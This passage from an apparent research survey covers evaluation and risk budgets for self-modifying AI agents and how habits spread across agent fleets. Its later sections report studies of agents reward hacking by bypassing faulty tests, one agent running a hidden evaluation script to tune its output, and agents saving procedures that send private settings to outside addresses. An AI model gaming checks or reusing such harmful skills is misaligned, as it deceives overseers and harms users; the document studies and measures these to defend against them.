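Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently good and bad changes appear in that evidence. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of any set of observations in the two cases. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80% for any evaluator that uses only this evidence. An evaluator that rejects only 10% of good changes must then accept at least 70% of bad ones.

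*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which a safe and an unsafe update look identical to the evaluator. In one simple grid world, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The original evaluator sees only the task reward and the number of steps. Four updates all earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. Any rule that uses only those two numbers must treat all four updates alike, even if its threshold is changed or its confidence is recalibrated.

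DoppelVet avoids this problem by looking for a second update that gives the original evaluator the same evidence but behaves visibly differently. It runs both updates from the same starting state and asks a model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, reversing the order of the updates the second time, and averages the answers. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

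Duan and colleagues ran 464 starting programs through ten generations of self-modification. Under the original evaluator, 30.39% of the runs became worse than their starting point at some stage, on a hidden measure that included side effects. With DoppelVet, the figure was 0.43%, or two runs. The best method that examined updates one at a time, which used four separate critics, reduced it to 6.68%. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe updates it had a chance to accept.

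The grid worlds are small enough for a computer to try every possible program, which makes alternatives easy to find. In tests with customer-service agents, policy violations fell only from 22.7% to 19.3% of conversations. When two written memories had the same reward but different safety results, the comparison picked the safer one in 17 of 28 cases, while guessing would be expected to pick it in 14. DoppelVet also shows only which of two updates seems less risky, and both can be unsafe.

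Some of the benefit comes from seeing the agent's full behaviour rather than from the comparison. On the grid worlds, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmful update a higher risk score than a harmless one 99.4% of the time when it judged them separately, and 99.6% with the comparison. Weaker models gained far more from the comparison. A company with a fleet may do best to start by examining what its evaluator records, because having more models read a log won't recover permission checks that the log omits.

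### Tests that repeat a misreading

An agent often writes its own tests. If it has misunderstood the task, the tests can repeat the misunderstanding, and the program can pass them and still be wrong. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from chip design, where an engineer asks an assistant to "preserve throughput". This could mean one transfer in every cycle or a certain average rate under uneven traffic. An assistant that assumes one meaning will probably test for that meaning as well.

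In the coding fleet, a copy that reads "should" in the release guide as advice may write a test that passes when a release goes ahead after a failed permission check. That behaviour is dangerous, but an evaluator built on the same model may find the test reasonable.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) looked for this problem and did not find it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from precise specifications, five times each, and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs were correct, but the tests were incomplete. When the researchers planted 46 faults in the services, the builder's tests detected 85% of them on average. A new instance of the same model, given only the specification, wrote tests that detected 91%. After it read the program and added more tests, they detected 95%.

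One planted fault changed the scope of a key that prevents duplicate requests. The specification tied the key to a user, but the fault tied it to a single login session. The builder had implemented the per-user key correctly but never tested that behavior, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected only 85%, no more than the builder's own tests. A fresh start therefore helped more here than a different model. However, the study included only one alternative model, which may have been worse at writing tests, and the new Claude instance did extra work as well as starting fresh. The builder also never misread the specification, so the experiment can't show whether a new instance of the same model would have repeated a misreading.

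### Tests with a true answer

Much of this concerns evaluators that make judgements, so an obvious remedy is to use tests with a correct answer. A list is either sorted or it isn't, and a proof checker applies the same rules whichever model wrote the proof. An agent can't benefit from resembling such an evaluator. The rule-based checker in the dossier experiment shows this advantage on a small scale.

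The reply is right about the checked property, but each kind of check is limited in what it establishes, as Wang explains for hardware and Kadaboina for records of decisions.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | Correct behaviour in the cases tried | All other cases |
| Search up to a fixed number of steps | No violation within those steps | Violations that take longer |
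| Formal proof | The stated property, under the stated assumptions | Whether the property is the right one and the assumptions hold |
| Fixed check of a decision's record | The record matches its sources | Whether the decision was sound |

A proof checker makes almost no random errors, so nearly all its remaining errors come from blind spots. Suppose the company requires a proof that every release that passes its tests goes live within ten minutes. A tool that skips the permission check can meet this requirement, so all 1,000 copies could skip the check and still submit valid proofs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their router system, which can approve an incomplete job if someone left a requirement off the list. However, people can inspect and correct a written requirement. If the company adds that no release may go live without a successful permission check, it closes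 the gap for every copy at once.

Sion and April point out that checking a program against its specification cannot show whether the specification captures what people need or whether the real environment matches the assumptions. They assign the first question to human approval and the second to monitoring after release.

The software that runs the checks can be wrong too. In Sion and April's experiment, the test runner did not supply the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed even on correct programs. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They discovered it because a builder agent objected to the failures. If the fault had made the tests pass instead, the agents would have had no reason to object.

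## Risk budgets for one agent and for many

Even an evaluator without a blind spot makes random errors, and these add up as an agent keeps changing itself. A risk budget caps the sum of the false acceptance rates over a series of decisions. For example, a budget of 5% split equally over 100 decisions allows a rate of 0.05% for each. By the union bound, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe change across all 100 is then at most 5%.

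The union bound holds however failures depend on one another, so a company could put a whole fleet under one risk budget. But a fleet makes far more decisions than a single agent, so its evaluator would have to accept fewer unsafe changes per decision to stay within the same budget, and such an evaluator usually accepts fewer good changes too.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Statistical Gödel Machine, which uses a statistical test where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. The statistical version handles each proposal in four steps.

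1. A proposer suggests a change to the current version, such as a new training setting.
2. The system runs the current and the changed version in pairs, with the same random seed for both, and records each difference in performance.
3. It calculates a lower confidence bound for the true average difference.
4. It adopts the change if the bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps the current version.

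In the simplest form of the test, the lower bound is

D − (b − a)√[ln(1/δ)/(2n)],

where D is the average difference over n pairs, a and b are the smallest and largest possible differences, and δ is this decision's share of the budget. If the change brings no real improvement, the bound exceeds zero with probability at most δ.

Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions under a budget of 5%, so δ is 0.1% for each decision. On 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, a changed version must solve about 11.8 percentage points more tasks than the current one to be accepted. If 1,000 such agents share the budget, they make 50,000 decisions, δ falls to one in a million, and the threshold rises to 16.6 points. Testing each change on 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000 would bring the threshold back to 11.8 points. A shared budget can therefore be practical if random error is the only problem and the company has enough fresh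 tasks.

Wu and colleagues also divide the budget unequally. Over six rounds with a budget of 10%, their harmonic schedule gives the first round 4.1%, the second round half of that, the third round a third of that, and so on. A variant uses a share only when a proposal does well enough in a short first screening to get a longer test. This saves the larger shares for promising changes.

Their default test lets the system check results as they arrive. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + X after each pair, where X is the difference scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the change brings no improvement, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 5%, the system adopts a change once the stake reaches 20.

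However, the published procedure carries the stake over from one proposal to the next. A good proposal can raise the stake above 20, and a slightly harmful one could then pass. To cover a series that includes real improvements, the system would have to reset the stake to 1 for each proposal and give each its own share of the risk budget.

In a test on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark, the system accepted one of ten proposed training changes. That change raised accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% over 30 pairs of runs. On another benchmark, ImageNet-100, the system rejected a change that scored 2.9 points better in a screening with four pairs of runs but 4.0 points worse in a longer test with twelve.

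Wu and colleagues call a change harmful if it lowers average performance, so unless the performance measure counts skipped permission checks, the budget offers no protection against a tool that skips them.

### SEA and an unlimited series of changes

The harmonic schedule requires the number of rounds in advance, which an agent that runs indefinitely doesn't have. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes SEA, a system for coding agents that spreads its budget δ₀ over an unlimited series. The share for the k-th tested edit is

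δₖ = δ₀/[3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)].

These shares add up to δ₀. The first edit gets 61% of the budget, the second 12% and the tenth 0.5%. If the constant were 2 instead of 3.39, the shares would add up to 69% more than the budget.

SEA keeps the language model fixed and proposes edits to the harness, such as a different step limit. It runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with matching seeds and calculates a lower bound on the gain that stays valid however often the system checks it. SEA then subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifted the distribution of rewards, since changing the agent changes the situations it will face. SEA keeps the old harness if the result falls below a small tolerance.

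When Sengupta ran this evaluator without SEA's other methods on 52 software issues, it accepted no edits. The run solved 36 issues and a control with the same configuration solved 29, so chance alone can produce a difference of seven. Sengupta left the evaluator out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, while all the other scheduled components together took about 7. It is also unproven whether the guarantee holds when the agent's own proposals and edits shape the evidence.

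Newer tests try to be less conservative. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents one that also controls errors across rounds. In the paper's experiments, this test led to higher final scores than the Statistical Gödel Machine did.

### Bounded risk and unbounded improvement

An evaluator could stay within any budget by rejecting everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore sets two conditions for an agent that keeps modifying itself forever. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at step n, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that the evaluator accepts the change, given that it is safe. The conditions are

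Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

The first keeps the total risk finite. The second means that if all the proposals were safe, the expected number of acceptances would grow without limit.

Scrivens proves that many evaluators cannot meet both conditions, because at every step

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

with β between 0 and 1. To see where this comes from, consider the evidence on which the evaluator accepts a change. For each piece of evidence, take the ratio of its probability under a safe change to its probability under an unsafe one. Averaging this ratio over the accepted evidence from unsafe changes, and counting rejected evidence as zero, gives TPRₙ. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then splits the result into C and a power of δₙ. The constant C depends only on how different safe and unsafe changes look to the evaluator.

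For example, suppose the evaluator's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages one standard deviation apart (the separation). One valid form of the bound is TPRₙ ≤ 2.72 × δₙ^(2/3), so cutting the false acceptance rate δₙ by a factor of 1,000 cuts the limit on the true acceptance rate TPRₙ by a factor of 100. If the evaluator allows a false acceptance rate of 1/n² at step n, the total risk is 1.64. The expected number of accepted safe changes is at most about 10, even if the agent runs forever and proposes nothing unsafe.

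The theorem covers false acceptance rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p, for some p above 1. An evaluator whose rates fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln²n), might meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore adds a ceiling that applies to every way of dividing a budget B over N decisions:

U = N × TPR(B/N).

Here TPR(δ) is the highest true acceptance rate that any evaluator with the same evidence can achieve at false acceptance rate δ. Equal shares are best because each further increase in δ brings a smaller gain in true acceptances. For the two bell curves,

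TPR(δ) = Φ[Φ⁻¹(δ) + separation],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. With a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the ceiling is 18 accepted safe changes for 1,000 decisions and 87 for a million. A thousand times as many decisions yield less than five times as many improvements.

### When the limit applies

The impossibility theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any evidence a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one. It also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same over time, though Scrivens extends it to changing distributions under stricter conditions. The theorem treats changes as continuous, like adjustments to a model's weights. Edits to code and prompts are discrete, and Scrivens notes that the result may not apply to discrete changes.

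The ceiling can still illustrate how a budget works for code edits if the evaluator's scores resemble two overlapping bell curves. The ceiling depends heavily on the separation between the curves. For a million decisions with a budget of 1, a separation of 3 raises the ceiling from 87 to about 40,000, and a separation of 5 raises it to about 600,000. Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 across three physical control systems, which would put the ceiling below two.

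The theorem also applies to a panel of evaluators that accepts a change only when all members agree, because the panel is itself one evaluator. The panel can still do better than any single member if its members contribute different evidence and so increase the separation.

The exception is an evaluator that accepts a change only after a sound proof that it is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so it uses none of the budget. Scrivens gives an example for a controller that steers a vehicle past obstacles. Suppose the current version always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and that changing the parameters by an amount x shifts the path by at most L × x. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe. This check takes almost no computation, and it accepted 29% of the safe changes to a controller with 240 parameters.

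The check accepts or rejects changes like any other evaluator, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change is smaller than m/L, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap below that size. A learned classifier that happened to accept the same region would be equally safe, but nobody could rely on it without the proof.

A proof of this kind can also permit very little change. Scrivens calculated that a provably safe region for a model with about 7 billion parameters would have room for only about two small training steps. The second condition depends only on the number of accepted changes, so an agent could meet it with endless tiny adjustments around one safe version, however little they helped.

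The proof also depends on the definition of safety. In Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, all 18 learned classifiers failed the two conditions. The distance check accepted nothing unsafe in systems of up to 17,408 parameters, but in an experiment with a language model, a stricter safety test based on 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler test had missed.

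### One budget or a thousand

For the fleet of 1,000 coding agents, much depends on who holds the risk budget. Scrivens leaves systems with many agents as an open problem, so the calculation here applies the ceiling formula with a separation of 1. It assumes that each agent makes 1,000 decisions about changes to itself.

If the whole fleet has a budget of 1, each of the million decisions gets a false acceptance rate of one in a million. The fleet can then accept at most about 87 safe changes. Even if each change goes to a different agent, more than 900 agents never improve.

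If each agent has its own budget of 1, each decision gets a rate of one in 1,000, and each agent can accept about 18 safe changes. This meets the same limit as before for a single agent, but the fleet's risk ceiling is now 1,000 because the agents' budgets add up.

The figure of 87 is calculated as if all million proposals were safe, and the ceiling of one unsafe acceptance as if all were unsafe. If 90% are safe, the fleet accepts on average at most about 78 safe changes and 0.1 unsafe ones.

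A budget of 1 is also generous. It limits the expected number of unsafe acceptances, but the chance of at least one can still be 63% if every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent. A fleet budget of 5% would lower the ceiling from 87 safe changes to about 8.

### Testing once and copying to all

The company can save most of the risk budget by testing each change once and installing it on every agent. A thousand decisions then cover the whole fleet. With a budget of 1, about 18 safe changes pass, and all 1,000 agents get them.

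| Arrangement | Decisions | Safe changes accepted, if all are safe | Safe installations | Unsafe changes accepted, if all are unsafe | Agents that each unsafe change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, one fleet budget of 1 | 1,000,000 | 87 | 87 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate tests, a budget of 1 per agent | 1,000,000 | 18,300 | 18,300 | 1,000 | 1 |
| One test for all, a budget of 1 | 1,000 | 18 | 18,300 | 1 | 1,000 |

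Testing once produces as many safe installations as giving each agent a separate budget, but lowers the risk ceiling from 1,000 to 1. The ceiling is lower because an unsafe change installed on 1,000 agents counts as one event. Both approaches average 1,000 unsafe installations, but when the company tests once, they all come from the same mistake and happen at the same time.

If the company instead limits unsafe installations to one on average, copying alone has no benefit. The budget for the 1,000 decisions falls to 0.001, and the expected number of safe installations returns to 87.

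Copying frees up resources for better tests. Suppose a batch of tests gives a separation of 1, and further batches provide independent evidence. Separation grows with the square root of the number of batches, so 25 batches raise it to 5. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the evaluator can then accept about 60% of safe changes. A thousand decisions need 25,000 batches, compared with a million for testing every agent's changes separately.

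More batches don't help against a blind spot, and every agent now depends on that one decision. The company also gives up changes that would suit a single service, since a tool that helps with payments may be useless for the search index.

### When every test uses the same benchmark

These budgets assume that each test gives fresh evidence. But an agent often uses the score of its last change to design the next one, which is then tested on the same tasks. Cai and colleagues note that later proposals may therefore depend on the test suite itself.

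Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 tasks happens to contain many long files. A change that handles long files well but short ones badly gets a high score, so the agent makes more changes of that kind. Each improves the score and may make the agent worse at ordinary work. A confidence bound doesn't account for this, because it assumes the change was chosen without using the test tasks. Dividing the error rate by the number of tests corrects for multiple attempts, but the agent's choice of changes still depends on the test tasks.

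One remedy is to collect new tasks for every decision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires the agent to finalise a change before anyone draws the test sample. If the agent revises the change after seeing the result, it needs another sample. The method uses a second sample to compare the everyday evaluator with a more reliable reference, such as a panel of people, because a change may earn undeserved marks by altering the agent's style. The guarantee is only as good as that reference, and Lonkar has not tested the method on real agents.

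*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, which allows a fixed set of test tasks to be reused to evaluate a whole series of changes. In each round, the agent submits several candidates. The evaluator tells it which one was accepted, or that all were rejected, but gives no scores or details about individual tasks.

The decisions still reveal something about the test tasks, but only a limited amount. For any given history of decisions, the next candidates would be the same whatever the test tasks were. Each comparison that could follow from that history is therefore a valid test, and REUSE divides its budget among all the histories that could have occurred. If the agent submits K candidates per round and has had p changes accepted before round t, the share for each comparison is

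δ = α/[t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K],

where α is the total budget and H is the number of possible histories with p acceptances. H equals K^p times the number of ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds.

With eight candidates per round and three earlier acceptances, there are about 80 million possible histories by round 100. One comparison's share of a 5% risk budget is then about 4 in 10^16. If REUSE uses half of that share for the decision itself, and the old and new versions get different results on 200 tasks, the new version has to win about 157 of them, compared with 113 in an ordinary test at the 5% level.

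With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change improves average performance on tasks of the same kind. This guarantee holds only if the test tasks are a random sample that played no role in developing the agent, and the agent learns about them only through the decisions to accept or reject changes.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that improves a program for classifying forest types. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, with 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, a rule that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 changes that brought no improvement on separate data, about 19% of the changes it accepted. That share was 20.7% for the worst method and zero for REUSE.

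| Rule | Accepted changes per run | Without real improvement, all 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Budget split equally over all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Taking the best score led to almost the same final accuracy as REUSE, so the mistaken acceptances did little lasting damage in this experiment. They would matter more if a single bad change could leak a password. Like REUSE, the equal split made no mistakes, but its final gain was much smaller, and it lacks REUSE's guarantee for repeated use of the same examples.

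With REUSE, the score a new version needs would again rise slowly as the fleet grows. Suppose 1,000 copies each submit eight candidates per round, and the company installs the winner on every copy. In the same example, the new version would have to win about 175 of the 200 tasks instead of 157. But the rule about feedback would apply to all 1,000 copies. If one copy saw the individual scores and left them in a record that the others read, the guarantee would fail for the whole fleet.

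*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that reliable learning from a finite amount of data, whatever the data look like, also requires a limit on the complexity of everything the agent can turn itself into. For example, suppose a learner fits a curve to data and may add another bend whenever this improves its results. With no limit on the number of bends, it can eventually fit any pattern, including noise. The paper's rule therefore accepts a change only if it does better on independent data by a set margin and keeps the agent under a complexity cap that depends on the amount of training data.

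### What safeguards cost in practice

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured how stricter acceptance affects agents that learn to trade in financial markets. The agents wrote what they learned into skill documents, which they could update after each practice episode. The researchers compared open acceptance with a policy that checked each candidate for improvements and regressions, then tested the candidates on episodes that had not been used to choose them.

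The safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% and raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. An update counted as harmful if it worsened results on the unseen episodes, such as by lowering trading performance, whether or not it was unsafe in any other sense. Helpful updates rose from 9.3% to 29.5% of accepted updates.

Agreement between the selection tests and the results on unseen episodes hardly changed, from 56.9% without safeguards to 55.8% with them. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates, without becoming better at recognising good ones. In terms of the bell curves, the evaluator's threshold moved while the separation between the curves stayed about the same.

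The trade was still worthwhile in this experiment, since agents with safeguards did better on unseen episodes, especially those that differed most from the practice episodes. An operator can also resubmit a missed improvement later, but every retest uses up part of the risk budget.

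## Knowledge and habits passed between agents

So far, the thousand coding agents have had no shared store of lessons. An unsafe change reached many services only if several agents came up with it separately or the company installed it everywhere. If the agents can read one another's work, an error can also spread from one agent to another without anyone deciding to distribute it.

### What one agent can pass to another

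Some of what agents pass on is ready to run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent starts with its parent's code, including any faults. An agent can also load a skill that another agent saved.

Other channels carry information that the receiving agent has to interpret. A shared memory holds notes and lessons, and a shared record can hold each agent's submitted work and the evaluator's verdict. Agents can also send each other messages. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread through ordinary messages. One agent persuades others of an idea, and they write it into files, so it remains after the system clears their conversations.

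Suppose one of the coding agents writes a release tool that ignores a failed permission check. Another agent might copy the code, load it as a skill, or read a note that the new tool makes releases faster. An agent that has only the note must work out how the tool does this, so the note may spread the habit less effectively than the code.

### Faster improvement through sharing

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own line of ancestors, so a discovery in one branch never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares discoveries between branches. It selects a group of parents and pools their code changes, task logs, attempted solutions and results. Every parent reads the whole pool before it rewrites itself.

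Weng and colleagues compared this with isolated branches after both systems had produced the same number of agents. The best agent solved 71.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, with sharing and 56.7% without it. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The groups also repaired bugs in the agents' own code in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the isolated branches. But the two systems picked parents by different rules, so sharing may not explain the whole gain. Each group had only two agents, so it is unclear how well a pool with a thousand contributors would work.

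Raw logs are long, and an agent that reads them still has to guess which change affected the score. MetaShare, the system by Bhutani and colleagues, therefore evaluates each change first, then stores a short description of it with the amount by which the score rose or fell. Before the next round, an agent sees up to five changes that helped and up to five that did not, all from other branches.

Across five kinds of task, DGM-Hyperagents took 1.7 to 2.9 times as many generations as MetaShare to reach its best agent. The two systems' best agents had different scores, so these figures don't show how quickly each system reached the same score. MetaShare also used more tokens in two of the three domains where Bhutani and colleagues counted them.

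Shared notes can also help a cheaper model catch up with a better one. In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 collect the specifications of every desktop graphics card Nvidia had made. Without notes, a run cost $9.40 on average and took seven rounds. With notes from six earlier runs by the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $5.13 and took 4.5 rounds.

The last three of the six runs with notes all concluded that there were exactly 266 products. Xie thinks this suggests that the notes improved the agents' judgement. However, one of those runs justified the number by citing matching entries from earlier runs, and the Opus runs themselves had ended with totals between 265 and 303. The three runs may have copied an estimate from the notes.

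### From one case to many

While developing Forage V2, Xie found that an agent in one run had executed a hidden evaluation script and tuned its solution to the script's checks. The system then extracted lessons from that run as usual and saved the shortcut as legitimate advice, which later runs inherited. Xie discarded these experiments and gave the agents separate workspaces.

The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes directly. If each case reaches n other agents, and each adopts the habit because of that contact with probability a, then

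R = n × a.

Suppose an agent's work reaches six others, and each has a 10% chance of copying a bad habit from it. R, the average number of agents that copy the habit directly from one agent, is then 0.6, and a single case leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases in total, including itself. If the chance is 30%, R is 1.8. One case then leads on average to 1.8 new cases, followed by about 3.2 and then 5.8, and the growth continues until few agents are left without the habit.

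When all 1,000 agents read the same store, n is 999, so R exceeds 1 once a exceeds about 0.1%. A bad lesson that only one reader in 500 would adopt can therefore keep spreading. A test with a few dozen agents would probably never show the problem.

In practice, agents read only part of a large store, and good examples compete with bad ones. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this competition in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score without doing the task properly. In the study, agents read k examples of earlier work that had passed a flawed evaluator, then wrote their own.

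Let x be the share of cheats among the passing work. If x is small, an agent sees a cheat with probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that it passes honestly if it sees none. If agents never cheat unprompted, the share of cheats in the next round is about kxθ/u, which gives

R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.6 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly and 1.7 if they solve only 30%. The same habit would die out on easy tasks and spread on hard ones, where fewer honest solutions dilute it.

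Across all tasks in the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as work passed from one agent to the next. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, made up of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common and the justifications written into the code became more persuasive.

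The original cheaters were small open models that Hu and colleagues had trained in a way that produced cheating. Some much stronger models still copied them. After ten examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 5 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Many weaker models also almost never cheated, perhaps because they could not work out how to use the cheat.

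### Cheating in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating also spreads among released models that nobody has trained to cheat. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got around the tests to make the faulty one pass.

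When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and a label showing whether it had passed the visible tests and been accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Results from live teams may exaggerate the effect, because a cheat in the record can also be a sign that the problem is easy to cheat on. In later experiments, Vaid therefore planted the record and varied the number of accepted cheats in it.

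| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 77 percentage points. In a team of 16 agents with a shared record, the first cheat would lead to about 12 more (15 × 0.77).

Luna probably cheated so often without any cheat in view because a sentence in its instructions said that work counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among single agents who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence also explains how cheating could start in the live teams, where a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy.

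Catching a cheat did not necessarily stop other agents from using it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record with its label. Of the 172 agents that then read it, 59 (34%) cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy. An accepted cheat can look like permission, which would explain why the label makes such a difference. Even a rejected cheat shows a method that works on a problem no honest program can pass, which would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats too. If the method matters, an operator may need to remove rejected changes from the shared record as well as label them. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing them would stop the spread.

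The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

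Copying cannot explain all of the cheating. In each network, about 21 of the 191 agents that were not planted (11%) cheated. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents per network must have cheated without seeing a cheat. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, which may explain some of these cases.

Cheating also depended on the problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore come from differences between the problems.

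### What limited the spread

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the six commercial models that never copied the cheat. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and Hu and colleagues had found the opposite order in their setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5. Resistance therefore seems to depend on the model version and the task as well as the developer.

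This matters for a fleet because all its copies are probably about equally susceptible. A fleet of Claude Opus 5.5 agents might stop a habit that would spread widely through a fleet of Luna agents. However, 84 cases without copying are compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 3.5%. If 999 other agents read a store, a copying rate of 0.1% is enough for R to reach 1.

Habits also carried over poorly through written notes. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents and passing on only a summary may remove much of the habit, though this experiment included only one round of notes.

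Warnings helped too, especially if they arrived before anyone had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, one chat message in which an honest agent named the faulty test reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the cheat already had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note from an honest agent in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

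All these experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that no honest program could pass, which puts unusual pressure on an agent to cheat. In most of them, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The results show that a habit can spread quickly once it has started under such pressure, but not how often one would start in an ordinary fleet.

### Harmful procedures saved as skills

A skill can carry a habit further than a note because it tells the next agent exactly what to do. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call skill misevolution, in which an agent saves a harmful procedure and follows it again in a later, harmless task. In one example, a user asks for a code repository that automatically sends its private settings to an outside address, and tells the agent to save this as the standard set-up. When a user asks for the standard set-up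 in a later session, the agent includes the transfer.

The researchers ran agents through 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Malicious requests alternated with related harmless ones, and the last three tasks in each sequence were harmless requests in a new session. The researchers cleared everything except the skill library between tasks, so any harm the library added in the new session had to come through a saved skill.

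They tried 21 combinations of agent software and methods for saving skills, all with the language model MiniMax-M2.7. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21, loaded them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. In the worst combination, 31% of the new-session tasks ended in harm. The methods often also made agents more useful, so an operator who looked only at completed tasks could have chosen a dangerous one.

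Most of this harm came from practice on malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate test of two combinations, harm was 16% without malicious tasks and rose to 35% after three. It is unclear why the 16% figure is so much higher than 1.5%, but the rise to 35% suggests that a few malicious tasks can be enough to increase harm.

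The researchers then tested safeguards on one agent system, OpenClaw, with two methods of saving skills. SafeEvolve, their own safeguard, checks a skill for risky steps when the agent writes it and uses the skill's record of harm to decide whether later tasks should load it. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill is still useful.

| Safeguard | Unsafe skill loaded | Harm in the new session | New-session tasks completed |
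|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of fixed security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

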